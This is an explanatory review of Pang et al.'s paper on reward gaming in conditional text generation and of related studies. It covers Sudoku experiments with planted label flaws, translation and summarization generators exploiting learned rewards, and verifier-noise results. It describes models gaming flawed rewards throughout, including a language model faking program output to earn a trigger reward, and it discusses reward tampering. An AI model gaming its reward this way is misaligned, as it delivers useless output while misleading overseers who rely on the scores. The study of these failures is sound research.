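# Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation (Pang et al., 2023)

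## The paper's question and what was known before it

Conditional text generation means producing an output text from a given input, as in machine translation, summarization and dialogue. Researchers usually train a generator by maximum likelihood, adjusting a neural network to make the reference output for each input more probable. Many now add a second stage, in which they train another model on human judgments to score texts, then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the generator towards outputs that score well. The scoring model is a learned reward, also known in other work as a reward model or a proxy reward. OpenAI built ChatGPT with a method of this kind.

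*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* is about how that second stage goes wrong. Richard Yuanzhe Pang, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He of New York University wrote it with Thibault Sellam and Ankur Parikh of Google DeepMind. They posted it on 16 November 2022 and gave a talk on it in Toronto in July 2023, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They call it a "discussion piece". Researchers who work on games and robots had known about the problem for years, and Pang and colleagues wanted people who build text generators to take notice. Their fairly narrow question is whether a learned reward can be trusted as a training target if it does well on held-out data, meaning labelled examples kept out of its training to test it.

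### From human labels to a trained generator

Researchers first collect texts with human labels, which may be ratings, marked errors, or choices between two outputs for the same input. They then train a model, the learned reward, to predict those labels. Finally, they run reinforcement learning on a separate set of inputs, using the learned reward to score the outputs. In the slides for their ACL talk, Pang and colleagues give the example of a translation that contains the words "advantageous private enterprises". An expert marks "advantageous" as a mistake, so that word is labelled 0 and the words next to it are labelled 1. The learned reward predicts these labels for new translations, and the translation model is trained to make the predicted values as high as possible.

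A held-out test set comes from the same distribution as the reward's training data, whereas the generator's texts shift with every update towards whatever the reward scores highly. Suppose the learned reward wrongly gives top marks to one text in a thousand. This error will barely affect the held-out score, but if such texts are the easiest way to get a high reward, they may make up most of the generator's output by the end of training.

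The details of the update show why. A generator writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and whatever it has written so far, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and moves on. Pang and colleagues train with REINFORCE, a method from 1992. The generator writes a text, the learned reward scores it, and the update makes each token in the text more probable in proportion to the reward that followed:

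∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

Here J is the average reward, which training is meant to increase, θ is the generator's weights, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change them. E is an average over texts sampled from the generator. The sum runs over positions t in the text; s_t is the input plus the tokens before position t, a_t is the token chosen there, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the generator gave that token. Q̂ is the sum of the rewards from position t to the end. In practice the researchers subtract a baseline from Q̂, such as the average reward over the last 50 updates, so that tokens in below-average texts become less probable.

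The formula accounts for quality only through the reward. If a bad text scores well, its tokens become more probable, so the generator samples similar texts more often and training reinforces them again. A rare fault in the learned reward can therefore become a common fault in the output. Pang and colleagues argue that the choice between REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a newer and more stable algorithm, makes no difference here, because an algorithm that reliably reaches high reward will also reach it where the reward is wrong. This is plausible, but they ran no experiments with PPO.

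Training starts from a generator that maximum-likelihood training has already produced, and a penalty discourages it from straying too far from there. The full objective is:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) − β( log π_θ(y | x) − log p_MLE(y | x) ) ]

x is the input, y the output, and R(x, y) the total score from the learned reward. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the current generator gives to the whole output, and p_MLE(y | x) is the probability that the starting generator gave it. The weight β sets the price of moving away. If the current generator makes some text ten times as probable as the starting one did, the difference of (natural) logarithms is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the text loses 0.23 from its reward. Averaged over samples, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two generators, hence the name KL penalty. It measures distance only. A bad text that the starting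 generator already found probable costs next to nothing.

### What counts as reward gaming

Pang and colleagues define reward gaming as training that converges to a high learned reward while the generator produces low-quality text with some undesirable pattern. They also give the more common definition, in which the learned reward rises over time while true quality falls or stays flat. True quality is whatever the learned reward stands in for, usually human judgment. Their own definition doesn't compare reward and quality over time, so it includes a generator that wrote badly at the start and still writes badly at the end, provided its learned reward is high.

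This makes reward gaming easier to demonstrate than overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. To show overoptimization, an experimenter has to measure quality at several strengths of optimization and find the turning point, but to show reward gaming in Pang and colleagues' sense, they only have to inspect the trained model's output.

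Pang et al. avoid the better-known term "reward hacking" because it also covers reward tampering, where a system interferes with the process that computes its reward. A translation model that overuses a favoured phrase does not interfere with that process. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already distinguished reward gaming from reward tampering. Its example of tampering was Super Mario World, where a player can execute arbitrary code from inside the game and so could in theory raise its own score.

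Usage of "reward hacking" and "reward gaming" was not settled in 2022, and it still varies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat tampering as a special case of hacking and find the distinction between tampering and gaming somewhat imprecise. The version published at the NeurIPS conference has "Reward Gaming" in its title instead. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) keeps "reward hacking" as the broad term and divides it into flawed reward signals and badly constrained environments, with a fuzzy boundary between them. All of Pang and colleagues' experiments fall under flawed reward signals.

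### Three ways for bad text to earn high reward

Pang and colleagues trace the trouble to the reward data, and distinguish three causes.

One cause of reward gaming is systematic labelling error. For example, annotators judging texts for a system that learns to negotiate might carelessly mark every long paragraph as effective. The learned reward then gives high scores to length, and the generator starts producing long nonsense. The slides have a similar case in which annotators accept as truthful anything that contains "according to Wikipedia". These errors matter because they share a feature that the reward model can learn, whereas random errors would only add noise.

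A spurious correlation can also occur naturally, even when every label is correct. For example, the translations in the reward data that contain "united nations" may all be good because of how the texts were chosen. It is then impossible to tell from the data whether the phrase makes a translation good or merely appears in good ones. A translation model trained on this reward may put "united nations" nearly everywhere and surround it with gibberish. The choice of annotators can also introduce a spurious correlation. If they rate one variety of a language above another, the generator may learn to favour that variety, though it doesn't indicate quality.

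Under covariate shift, the generator produces kinds of text that the reward data did not cover. No labels constrain the scores of these texts, so some may be high or low more or less by accident, and reinforcement learning will train the generator to produce the ones that score high.

The categories in the list overlap somewhat. The reward data lacked examples of gibberish containing "United nations", and a few hundred of them with low labels would have broken the correlation. So the natural correlations are also partly due to poor coverage, and covariate shift differs mainly in that the reward data contain no misleading feature at all.

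Pang et al. illustrate covariate shift with a negotiation agent that ended up writing incomprehensible sentences. The example, from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats et al., 2017), fits rather loosely. The agents bargained in English over books, hats and balls, each with private values for the items. An agent's reward was the number of points it won in the final deal, which didn't measure the quality of its English. The rules of the game fixed that number, so there was no learned reward and no reward training data whose coverage could fall short. Lewis and colleagues report that updating both agents at once "led to divergence from human language", so they kept one fixed and mixed in supervised updates. The overwhelming majority of the messages their model had not copied from its training data were then fluent English, so gibberish was not the main outcome. The case does show that a generator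 will neglect whatever its reward doesn't measure, but it is weak evidence about rewards learned from labels, and the argument for covariate shift has to rest on Pang et al.'s own experiments.

### What others had already shown

The same failure had turned up in video games by 2018. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which calls gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained learned reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's learned reward kept rising while its actual game score plummeted.

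For text, the important precedent is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. They followed the same three steps, including the KL penalty, to train summarizers for Reddit posts. To find out how far one can optimize against a learned reward, they trained summarizers with different values of β, so that some stayed close to the starting generator and others moved far away. People then compared the results with reference summaries written by the posts' own authors. Light optimization improved the summaries. Stronger optimization made them worse than the learned reward predicted, and eventually people liked the summaries less as their scores rose.

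This is a full overoptimization curve with human judges, which is much stronger evidence than anecdote, but it covers only an early version of a single learned reward. After a correction for length, people preferred the largest final summarizer's output to the reference summaries about 65% of the time, so the team could avoid overoptimization in practice.

Stiennon and colleagues did not establish why quality fell. They mention the learned reward's limited capacity and the narrow range of summaries it was trained on as possible reasons. In a separate test, they found that the learned reward was biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest learned reward they tested this way scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. This looks like a flaw a generator could exploit, but they did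 not test whether it caused the drop in quality.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, had already interpreted the curve as reward gaming by a language system. They gave three reasons why a learned reward can still be gamed: the reward model may learn imperfectly from its data, the data may cover too little, or the system's behaviour may fool the human judge. The second problem is the same as covariate shift. They also called for more examples of reward gaming, both in the wild and in controlled settings.

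On 19 October 2022, four weeks before Pang and colleagues posted their paper, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI posted *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It systematically measured how true quality changes as optimization proceeds, using a fixed model in place of human judges. Its abstract describes overoptimization as "frequently observed, but not carefully measured".

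The paper was early work on reward gaming in text generation, but not the first. Pang and colleagues write that people had rarely discussed the problem concretely in conditional text generation, which is fair, although the summarization curve is a very concrete example. They add a way to diagnose reward gaming by its cause. An experimenter who knows which flaw the reward data contain can check whether that flaw comes to dominate the generator's output, which can't be determined from a curve of quality against optimization.

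### Is every imperfect reward open to gaming?

Pang and colleagues also lean on a theoretical result from Skalse and colleagues, and they overstate it. The result concerns pairs of reward functions, one true and one a proxy. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward that a policy π earns (a policy is any rule for acting, and a text generator is one) and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

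J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, moving from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no two policies in the set are related this way, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

Pang and colleagues report that non-trivial unhackable pairs do not exist in theory. (A reward is trivial if all policies earn the same.) Skalse and colleagues proved a narrower result. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a non-trivial pair can be unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. But over a finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, every true reward has some non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable.

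Their example of a cleaning robot shows the difference. The true reward is one point for each room cleaned, out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, the pair is unhackable, as one can check by going through the eight possible policies. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, one time in ten, earns 0.1 from both rewards, while a policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, although its true reward is lower.

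Text generators sample their tokens, so stochastic policies are the natural comparison, and to that extent the remark errs toward the case that matters for text. But the proof needs a set of policies with some volume in the space of all policies. A network with a fixed number of weights can usually represent only a thin slice of that space, and Skalse and colleagues say that their account of infinite sets without such volume is incomplete.

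The more serious limit is that hackability concerns only what could happen. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no training run would come near either of them. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that it will take extensive empirical work to find out when hacking occurs and how severe it gets.

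## Controlled experiments: Sudoku grids with planted flaws

Pang and colleagues used Sudoku for their controlled experiments. A valid Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid of the digits 1 to 9 with no repeats in any row, column or three-by-three box. They write each grid row by row as a string of 81 digits, give the generator the first 36 to 80 of them, and have it write the rest. Any continuation that completes a valid grid counts as a success.

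A simple program could do this without a neural network. Pang et al. chose the task as a test case because accidental correlations are hard to control in ordinary text, whereas in Sudoku they can plant a flaw in the reward data, look for it in the output, and check validity exactly. The generator is tiny, with 43,000 parameters (adjustable weights), and the learned reward is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a grid is valid. If the average reward is 0.85, about 85% of the grids should therefore be valid.

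### Five hundred wrong labels

The first variant has planted labelling errors. The reward data contain a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. Of the 500,000 labelled valid, 500 are actually invalid, and all of these end in 7. No other example ends in 7, though about one valid grid in nine normally would. These mislabelled grids simulate systematic annotation errors, such as errors on sentences about rare topics.

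The classifier got 99.3% of a held-out test set right. Pang and colleagues then gave it 1,000 full-length invalid grids ending in 7, and it classified all of them as valid.

Only 0.05% of the examples have wrong labels, but these include every example ending in 7, so a final 7 always predicts the label "valid" in these data. The test set can't reveal the problem because it has the same wrong labels. About 25 of its 50,000 examples should be planted errors, and calling them valid counts as correct. Even with corrected labels, accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, to 99.25%.

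The researchers also tested the classifier on 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7 but had fewer than 81 digits. It rejected all of them despite the final 7, presumably because it had learned from the 100,000 truncated grids labelled invalid in its training data.

Soon after reinforcement learning began, the generator was exploiting the flaw. The vast majority of its outputs ended in 7, and the share settled at around 85%. The learned reward rose above 0.8, but the share of valid outputs stayed below 15% throughout training. A generator trained only by maximum likelihood, on the same 500,000 grids labelled valid, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

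The generator learned to end grids with a 7 because that one digit, in a known place, earns nearly full reward whatever comes before it, while completing a grid properly can mean getting 45 digits right. Once the generator reliably writes the final 7, the reward hardly distinguishes good earlier digits from bad ones, and only the KL penalty still favours the old behaviour.

### A reward that may check only the bottom row

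In the second variant, every label is correct. The reward data consist of 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 randomly sampled invalid ones. The last nine digits form the bottom row, which never repeats a digit in a valid grid but does in 99.9% of the invalid ones. That percentage is expected by chance, because nine random digits are all different with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 0.09%.

So the data contain only about 200 invalid grids with a clean bottom row. A classifier that checked only this row, ignoring the other 72 digits, would get those 200 wrong out of 400,000, for an accuracy of 99.95%. The actual classifier's accuracy of 99.9% is therefore no evidence that it had learned anything else about Sudoku.

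Pang and colleagues counted the generator's outputs over the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Last nine digits | Valid outputs (average reward) | Invalid outputs (average reward) |
|---|---|---|
| With a repeat | 0 | 13,053 (0.670) |
| Without a repeat | 9,638 (0.999) | 123,645 (0.983) |

That makes 146,336 outputs, with an average reward of

(13,053 × 0.670 + 9,638 × 0.999 + 123,645 × 0.983) / 146,336 ≈ 0.96.

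Only 9,638 of them, or 6.6%, were valid. The rewards encouraged the generator to avoid repeats in the last nine digits but gave it little reason to get the rest of the grid right. Among invalid outputs, those without a repeat in the last nine digits received 0.313 more reward than those with one. Getting the rest of the grid right added only another 0.016.

This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than the first variant. The paper gives no success rate for the start of training, so we can't tell from the table whether the generator got worse. A bottom row without repeats also isn't a symptom of gaming the way a final 7 is, because valid grids require it and a generator that was improving at Sudoku would produce more such rows.

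The bottom row can't fully explain the rewards either, because outputs with a repeat still earned 0.670 on average. This is probably because the generator's grids start with at least 36 digits copied from a valid grid, while the invalid grids in the reward data were random throughout. In the first variant, 300,000 of the invalid examples were valid grids with two cells swapped, which taught the classifier about nearly valid grids. The second variant had no such examples, so it probably combines a natural correlation with covariate shift.

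### Grids outside the reward data

The third variant isolates covariate shift. All 400,000 grids in the reward data end in 1, and the researchers made the invalid half by swapping pairs of digits in valid grids between one and twenty times. The classifier scored 96.5% on held-out data. It wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 ending in another digit. During reinforcement learning, the reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of the continuations were valid.

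The held-out errors did not reveal this. On familiar grids, the classifier was if anything too strict. If it accepts only one invalid grid in a thousand, nearly all of its 3.5% error must come from rejecting about 7% of the valid grids.

Pang and colleagues don't report how many of the generator's outputs ended in a digit other than 1, which would be the direct sign of the flaw, but the size of the reward is some indirect evidence. If 10% of outputs had been valid and the rest had been typical invalid grids from outside the data, the average reward would have been roughly 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.659 = 0.69. The actual average passed 0.8, so training had probably moved towards invalid grids that the classifier was especially likely to accept.

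### Objections to the design

The tuning method favours runs that game the reward. The researchers tried three values of β, the weight of the KL penalty (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), and kept whichever gave the highest learned reward on validation data. They acknowledge that a larger β may lower the learned reward while raising true quality. The method is realistic, since someone with no other measure of quality might well tune the same way. But the researchers could measure validity exactly, and plotting it against β would have shown how much the result depends on the tuning.

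The paper also leaves the starting point of the first variant unclear. If reinforcement learning began from the generator with the 74.7% success rate, validity must have fallen sharply almost at once, because even the first plotted average, which covers 2,000 steps, is below 15%. Alternatively, the random sampling used in training may produce far fewer valid grids than whatever method gave the 74.7%. The 60-point gap may therefore overstate the damage done by reinforcement learning. The rise in final 7s is harder to explain this way, since only 0.1% of the reference outputs end in 7.

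The experiment also lacks an important control, a run with 500 wrong labels scattered over invalid grids that have nothing in common. This would have shown whether the trouble came from the number of errors or from their concentration. The researchers used only REINFORCE, though they tried it with two baselines and got similar curves.

Pang et al. reply that they set out to show the "existence" of reward gaming, "not the certainty regardless of experimental settings", and they leave how easily it happens to future work. One clear case is enough to show existence, and the first variant provides it. They also argue that reward gaming could be common, since their settings were reasonable. The Sudoku experiments can't support that argument, because the researchers planted the flaws themselves.

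### Why 20% noise can do less harm than 0.05%

In 2026 several groups studied much higher rates of reward error when training language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method a program or another model checks each answer, for instance by running tests on code, and the result is the reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. Each time a problem came up, the model wrote 16 answers, and with probability p the researchers inverted every test result for all 16.

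Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. The average stayed within one percentage point of this at every noise level tested up to 20%, and was about two points lower at 30%. It fell to 0.806 at 40% noise and 0.355 at 50%. The 95% intervals are wide; at 20% noise, the interval for the difference from the noiseless average runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Their explanation starts from how the training algorithm uses rewards. It gives each answer an advantage,

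A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r_i is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 answers. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable. Inverting all the results turns each r_i into 1 − r_i, which simply reverses the sign of every advantage. The expected advantage is therefore

(1 − p)A_i + p(−A_i) = (1 − 2p)A_i.

At 20% noise the model still gets, on average, 60% of the original signal in the right direction, and at 50% it gets none. This result is exact only under simplifying assumptions, such as no limit on the size of an update, but it explains how training can still work despite so many errors. It also depends on the errors being redrawn each time. Plesner and colleagues write, "These controlled experiments do not model persistent verifier blind spots."

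Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a more general result. They define J as the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model, training improves accuracy whenever J is above zero, and noise affects the speed of learning but not the final result. Real training does not always follow this model. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), includes an experiment in which one Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

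J depends on the outputs used to measure it. On balanced test data, the Sudoku classifier had 99.3% accuracy and an almost perfect J of 0.986. But when the generator's average reward was 0.85, at most 15% of its outputs were valid. The classifier, which had not changed, must have been accepting more than 80% of the invalid outputs, so its J on the generator's outputs could be no higher than about 0.18.

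For the same reason, comparing 0.05% with 20% directly is misleading. The 20% is an error rate in the reward itself, while the 0.05% is an error rate in the data used to train the reward. The classifier trained on that data had a 100% error rate on the full-length invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried.

### Systematic errors in language models

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran something close to the missing control. Like the Sudoku experiments, theirs use a task with exact answers and planted flaws, but they plant the flaws directly in the checker. They trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers and compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. These are the success rates of the smaller of their two main models, with 1.7 billion parameters, after training:

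| Error in the checker | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did systematic rejections, because the model could learn to avoid the rejected format. The delay could still hurt results when the amount of training was fixed. For example, the other model, with 7 billion parameters, dropped from 93.5% to 80.0% when the checker rejected a random half of its correct answers. Systematic acceptance of wrong answers was the most harmful, causing learning to either stop early or reverse.

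The two trigger words had such different effects because the model behaved differently when it used them. It earned the reward for "Certainly" by starting its answer with the word, and then mostly reasoned correctly. It earned the reward for "python" by writing something like a program and making up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. Common triggers with a negative value tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive value tended to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to die out.

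That last finding seems to conflict with the Sudoku result, where a final 7 came to dominate the model's outputs even though it was rare in the reference outputs and usually wrong. The triggers in this comparison were three-word phrases that started out in 5% to 15% of answers, and the models trained for at most 300 steps. A single digit in a fixed place may be easier to learn, and the Sudoku runs were longer, but neither paper tests these explanations.

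Egashira and colleagues later found similar patterns with three newer algorithms, all closer to PPO than to REINFORCE, which supports Pang and colleagues on the choice of algorithm. The same patterns appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to very small networks.

Concentrated errors are worse than random ones because they don't cancel out. If errors are random, every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, so no feature of a wrong answer is rewarded more than any other. If the checker always accepts answers with a particular feature, each error pushes the model toward that feature, and the next batch contains more such errors. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) describe mathematically how wrong answers contribute more to the next update as their share of accepted answers grows, though other effects can offset this.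 They also prove that the record of training looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. In the Sudoku experiments, too, the reward curve alone would have suggested that training was succeeding.

The model also has to be able to produce the error. Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) that a wrong answer key reinforces a wrong answer only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Similarly, one of Egashira and colleagues' models never wrote "python" during training, so the planted flaw did not harm it.

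Even errors that a model can easily produce may be tolerable if they have nothing in common. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Most combinations of model and subject stayed close to normal performance with up to 30% of the answers replaced. The error for each question was consistent, but no single trick, like a final 7, worked on all the questions.

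Concentrated errors also arise without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning. After training, 94% of the outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But such errors don't always do damage. In an experiment with unit tests that accepted some wrong programs, the flaw inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged.

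## Experiments on real human ratings: translation and summarization

Pang and colleagues trained three more generators (two for translation and one for summarization) to test whether ordinary human ratings contain flaws that a generator will exploit. The rewards were learned from ratings that earlier projects had collected. The drawback is that no program can decide whether a translation is good, and they report no human ratings of the new outputs.

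### A reward for every token

One of the translation experiments uses Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method of rating translations by marking their errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply it to the output of leading English-German and Chinese-English systems and to some human translations. The translators highlighted errors and gave each a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. They marked at most five errors per segment (one or more sentences), keeping the most severe if there were more. To score the translations, Freitag and colleagues deducted 5 points for most major errors, 1 for most minor errors, and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors.

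Pang and colleagues turned Chinese-English ratings of this kind into labels of 0 or 1 for each token, as in the "advantageous private enterprises" example. They then converted a translation model into a classifier that reads the Chinese source and the whole English translation and estimates the probability that each English token is error-free. That probability is the token's reward. One passage in the paper describes the reward as the probability that the token is erroneous. This looks like a slip, because it contradicts their slides and the rest of the paper, and would train the generator to make mistakes.

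The experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in the data unmarked. During reinforcement learning, ellipses received rewards close to 1, and the share of sampled translations containing one rose to more than three quarters. The total reward also rose, but BLEU did not. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The maximum-likelihood translator scored 23.1, while the best reinforcement learning run scored 21.0, with β at 0.1.

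In other training runs, other tokens became frequent. One was "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the tokens in the reward data and was unmarked in about 95% of its occurrences. In one example, the reference translation says that 66 countries and regions have reported evidence of mosquito-borne Zika transmission since 2015. In the generator's version, they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In another run, "in accordance with" became frequent. In their slides, Pang and colleagues compare suppressing such tokens to a game of whack-a-mole. They suspect that others would become frequent instead, and that these might be harder to spot.

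### Why safe words pay

The reward for a translation is the sum of its token rewards, none of which is negative. Fixing a mistranslated word might raise its score from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 0.8. Adding an ellipsis that scores 0.98 gains more, and the generator can do it whatever the source text is. Ordinary words can have the same effect. In the "conduct" example, "have been able to conduct" has five words where "have reported" has two, so if every word scores close to 1, the longer phrase earns about three points more. Pang and colleagues print three examples, all containing some form of "been able to conduct", but don't report whether outputs grew longer overall.

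The KL penalty does little to stop this. With β at 0.1, the reward of 0.98 for an extra token exceeds the penalty until the generator makes that token about e^9.8, or 18,000, times as probable as it was at the start. Pang and colleagues point out that Anthropic researchers had used a β of only 0.001 in 2022. But the effect of β depends on the size of the reward, which can reach 30 for a translation of 30 tokens.

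Summing the token rewards may matter even more than the spurious correlation. The paper doesn't give the overall share of error-free tokens, so it's unclear how unusual 98.3% or 95% is. Freitag and colleagues' raters marked about two errors per Chinese-English machine translation. If a typical segment had 30 words and each error covered two of them, roughly 87% of words would be error-free, and "conduct" would be only somewhat more likely to be error-free than the average word. A run that averaged the token rewards instead would have helped to separate the two causes.

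The ratings also have gaps that the generator could exploit. Raters could mark omissions in the source text, but a reward on output tokens can't include those marks. Omissions made up 8.6% of the Chinese-English errors, and most were major. The "conduct" translation leaves out both Zika and the mosquitoes, which may not have lowered its reward. Garbled text was also very rare in the data, since most translations came from leading systems. Raters could mark a whole segment as too garbled to analyse, but this category made up less than 0.1% of the errors. So covariate shift probably contributed, although Pang and colleagues present the experiment as a case of natural correlation.

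Rewarding individual tokens can work. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024), Ramos, Almeida and colleagues used a metric that predicts error spans, and set each token's reward by the severity of the error. They trained translation models with 1.3 to 9 billion parameters and report better translations by both automatic and human evaluation. Their update weights each token by its own reward rather than by the sum of all later rewards. They also say that clipping, which limits the size of each update, helps keep long outputs from collecting disproportionately high rewards. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, which combines rewards from predicted error spans with a score for the whole translation from MetricX, a learned metric. *Mending the Holes* (2026) presents a series of failure cases showing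 that MetricX has exploitable flaws too.

### Two-token summaries

The reward in the summarization experiment encouraged the generator to write less, whereas a sum of positive rewards encourages it to write more. The task comes from *AgreeSum* (Pang, Lelkes et al., 2021), an earlier paper with the same lead author. *AgreeSum* collected clusters of news articles about the same event, and the goal was to write a summary that every article in the cluster supports. For 7,750 pairs of an article and a summary, five annotators each judged whether the article contained all the information in the summary, and the majority answer became the label. About half the labels were positive.

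Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and used it as the reward. The classifier was right 79% of the time, compared with about 50% for always giving the same answer. The shortest summary in its training data had 7 tokens, but after reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the generated summaries had at most 2.

Pang et al. attribute this to covariate shift, since the classifier had never seen such short summaries. But they grant that a nearly empty summary can technically count as faithful. A summary that makes no claims contains no information missing from the article, so even a perfect classifier would accept it. Adding thousands of two-token summaries to the reward data would not have helped, because annotators answering the same question honestly would have labelled most of them faithful.

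The problem then is that the reward measures only faithfulness, while the task also requires summaries to be informative. Each extra claim adds a risk that some article won't support it, so the safest summary says almost nothing.

The 2021 paper supports this reading. Pang, Lelkes and colleagues trained a summarizer with a similar faithfulness reward, but combined it with supervised training and a second classifier that learned to tell generated summaries from human-written ones. Human raters judged 66.0% of its summaries faithful to their articles, against 54.0% for the best comparable summarizer without the faithfulness reward. When the researchers removed the second classifier, the quality of the summaries collapsed. They explained that the faithfulness classifier "does not encourage language quality", which is a problem with what the reward measures rather than with the coverage of its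 data.

The two-token summaries still meet the paper's definition of reward gaming, because they earn high reward and are useless. Covariate shift would be a better explanation if the summaries contained false or meaningless text that annotators would have rejected. Pang and colleagues print no examples, so readers can't check whether they do.

### Repetition in long translations

The other translation experiment is a better example of covariate shift. Its reward is BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference and predicts how a person would rate it. Sellam and Parikh, two of the paper's authors, had helped create BLEURT, and *BLEURT* (2020) set out their goal of keeping learned metrics reliable on text unlike their training data. Pang and colleagues used a small version of BLEURT to train a German-English translator, and the score on the test set rose from 63.9 to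 65.5.

The researchers measured repetition as the share of three-token sequences that had already occurred in the same text. Of the 247,157 rated translations in BLEURT's training data, only 58, or 0.02%, had a share above 40%, and only 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. The researchers therefore tested the translator on German inputs of more than 180 tokens. The reference translations of these inputs averaged 12% repeats. The translator's outputs became more repetitive as BLEURT scores rose, and the problem persisted even at large values of β.

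BLEURT did not discourage this repetition. Over the first 45,000 training steps, translations of long inputs with more than 40% repetition scored 42.7 on average, while those with less than 20% scored 42.3. This difference helps explain why the reward failed to stop the repetition, but 0.4 is a weak incentive, so it is a poorer explanation of what caused it. Part of the cause may be that maximum-likelihood training often already makes repetitive text probable, in which case the KL penalty would do little to prevent it.

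The averages also mix outputs from early and late in training. Scores and repetition both rose over time, so the repetitive outputs probably came from later steps on average, when other outputs were scoring better too. At any given step, BLEURT may have scored the less repetitive outputs higher. Comparing repetitive and non-repetitive translations of the same input would have shown which BLEURT scores higher.

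The rise in the test score is weak evidence that the translator improved, because Pang and colleagues measured success with the same metric they used for training. The repetition concerns a small subset of inputs, and some of the plotted averages are based on about 140 translations from 3,000 training steps.

### Hotel reviews in place of translations

BLEURT can fail much more badly. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models in six language directions to optimize several metrics, one at a time. The model generated 12 candidate translations of each source sentence, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. These are the relative changes from optimizing BLEURT, measured where BLEURT was highest. COMET is another metric learned from human ratings. A fall of more than 100% means that its score became negative.

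| Direction | BLEURT (%) | BLEU (%) | COMET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0 | −100.0 | −435.0 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0 | −96.8 | −349.4 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2 | −51.2 | −8.0 |
| German to English | +0.4 | −1.3 | +2.6 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7 | −7.1 | +12.0 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3 | −3.7 | +1.0 |

The English-German translation model had largely stopped translating. Its two most frequent outputs were German hotel reviews praising the location and the helpful staff, identical except for one capital letter. Together they made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test set outputs, about 36%. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well against any reference. When the reference was the letter "a", BLEURT gave the review 0.897, where most scores fall between 0 and 1.

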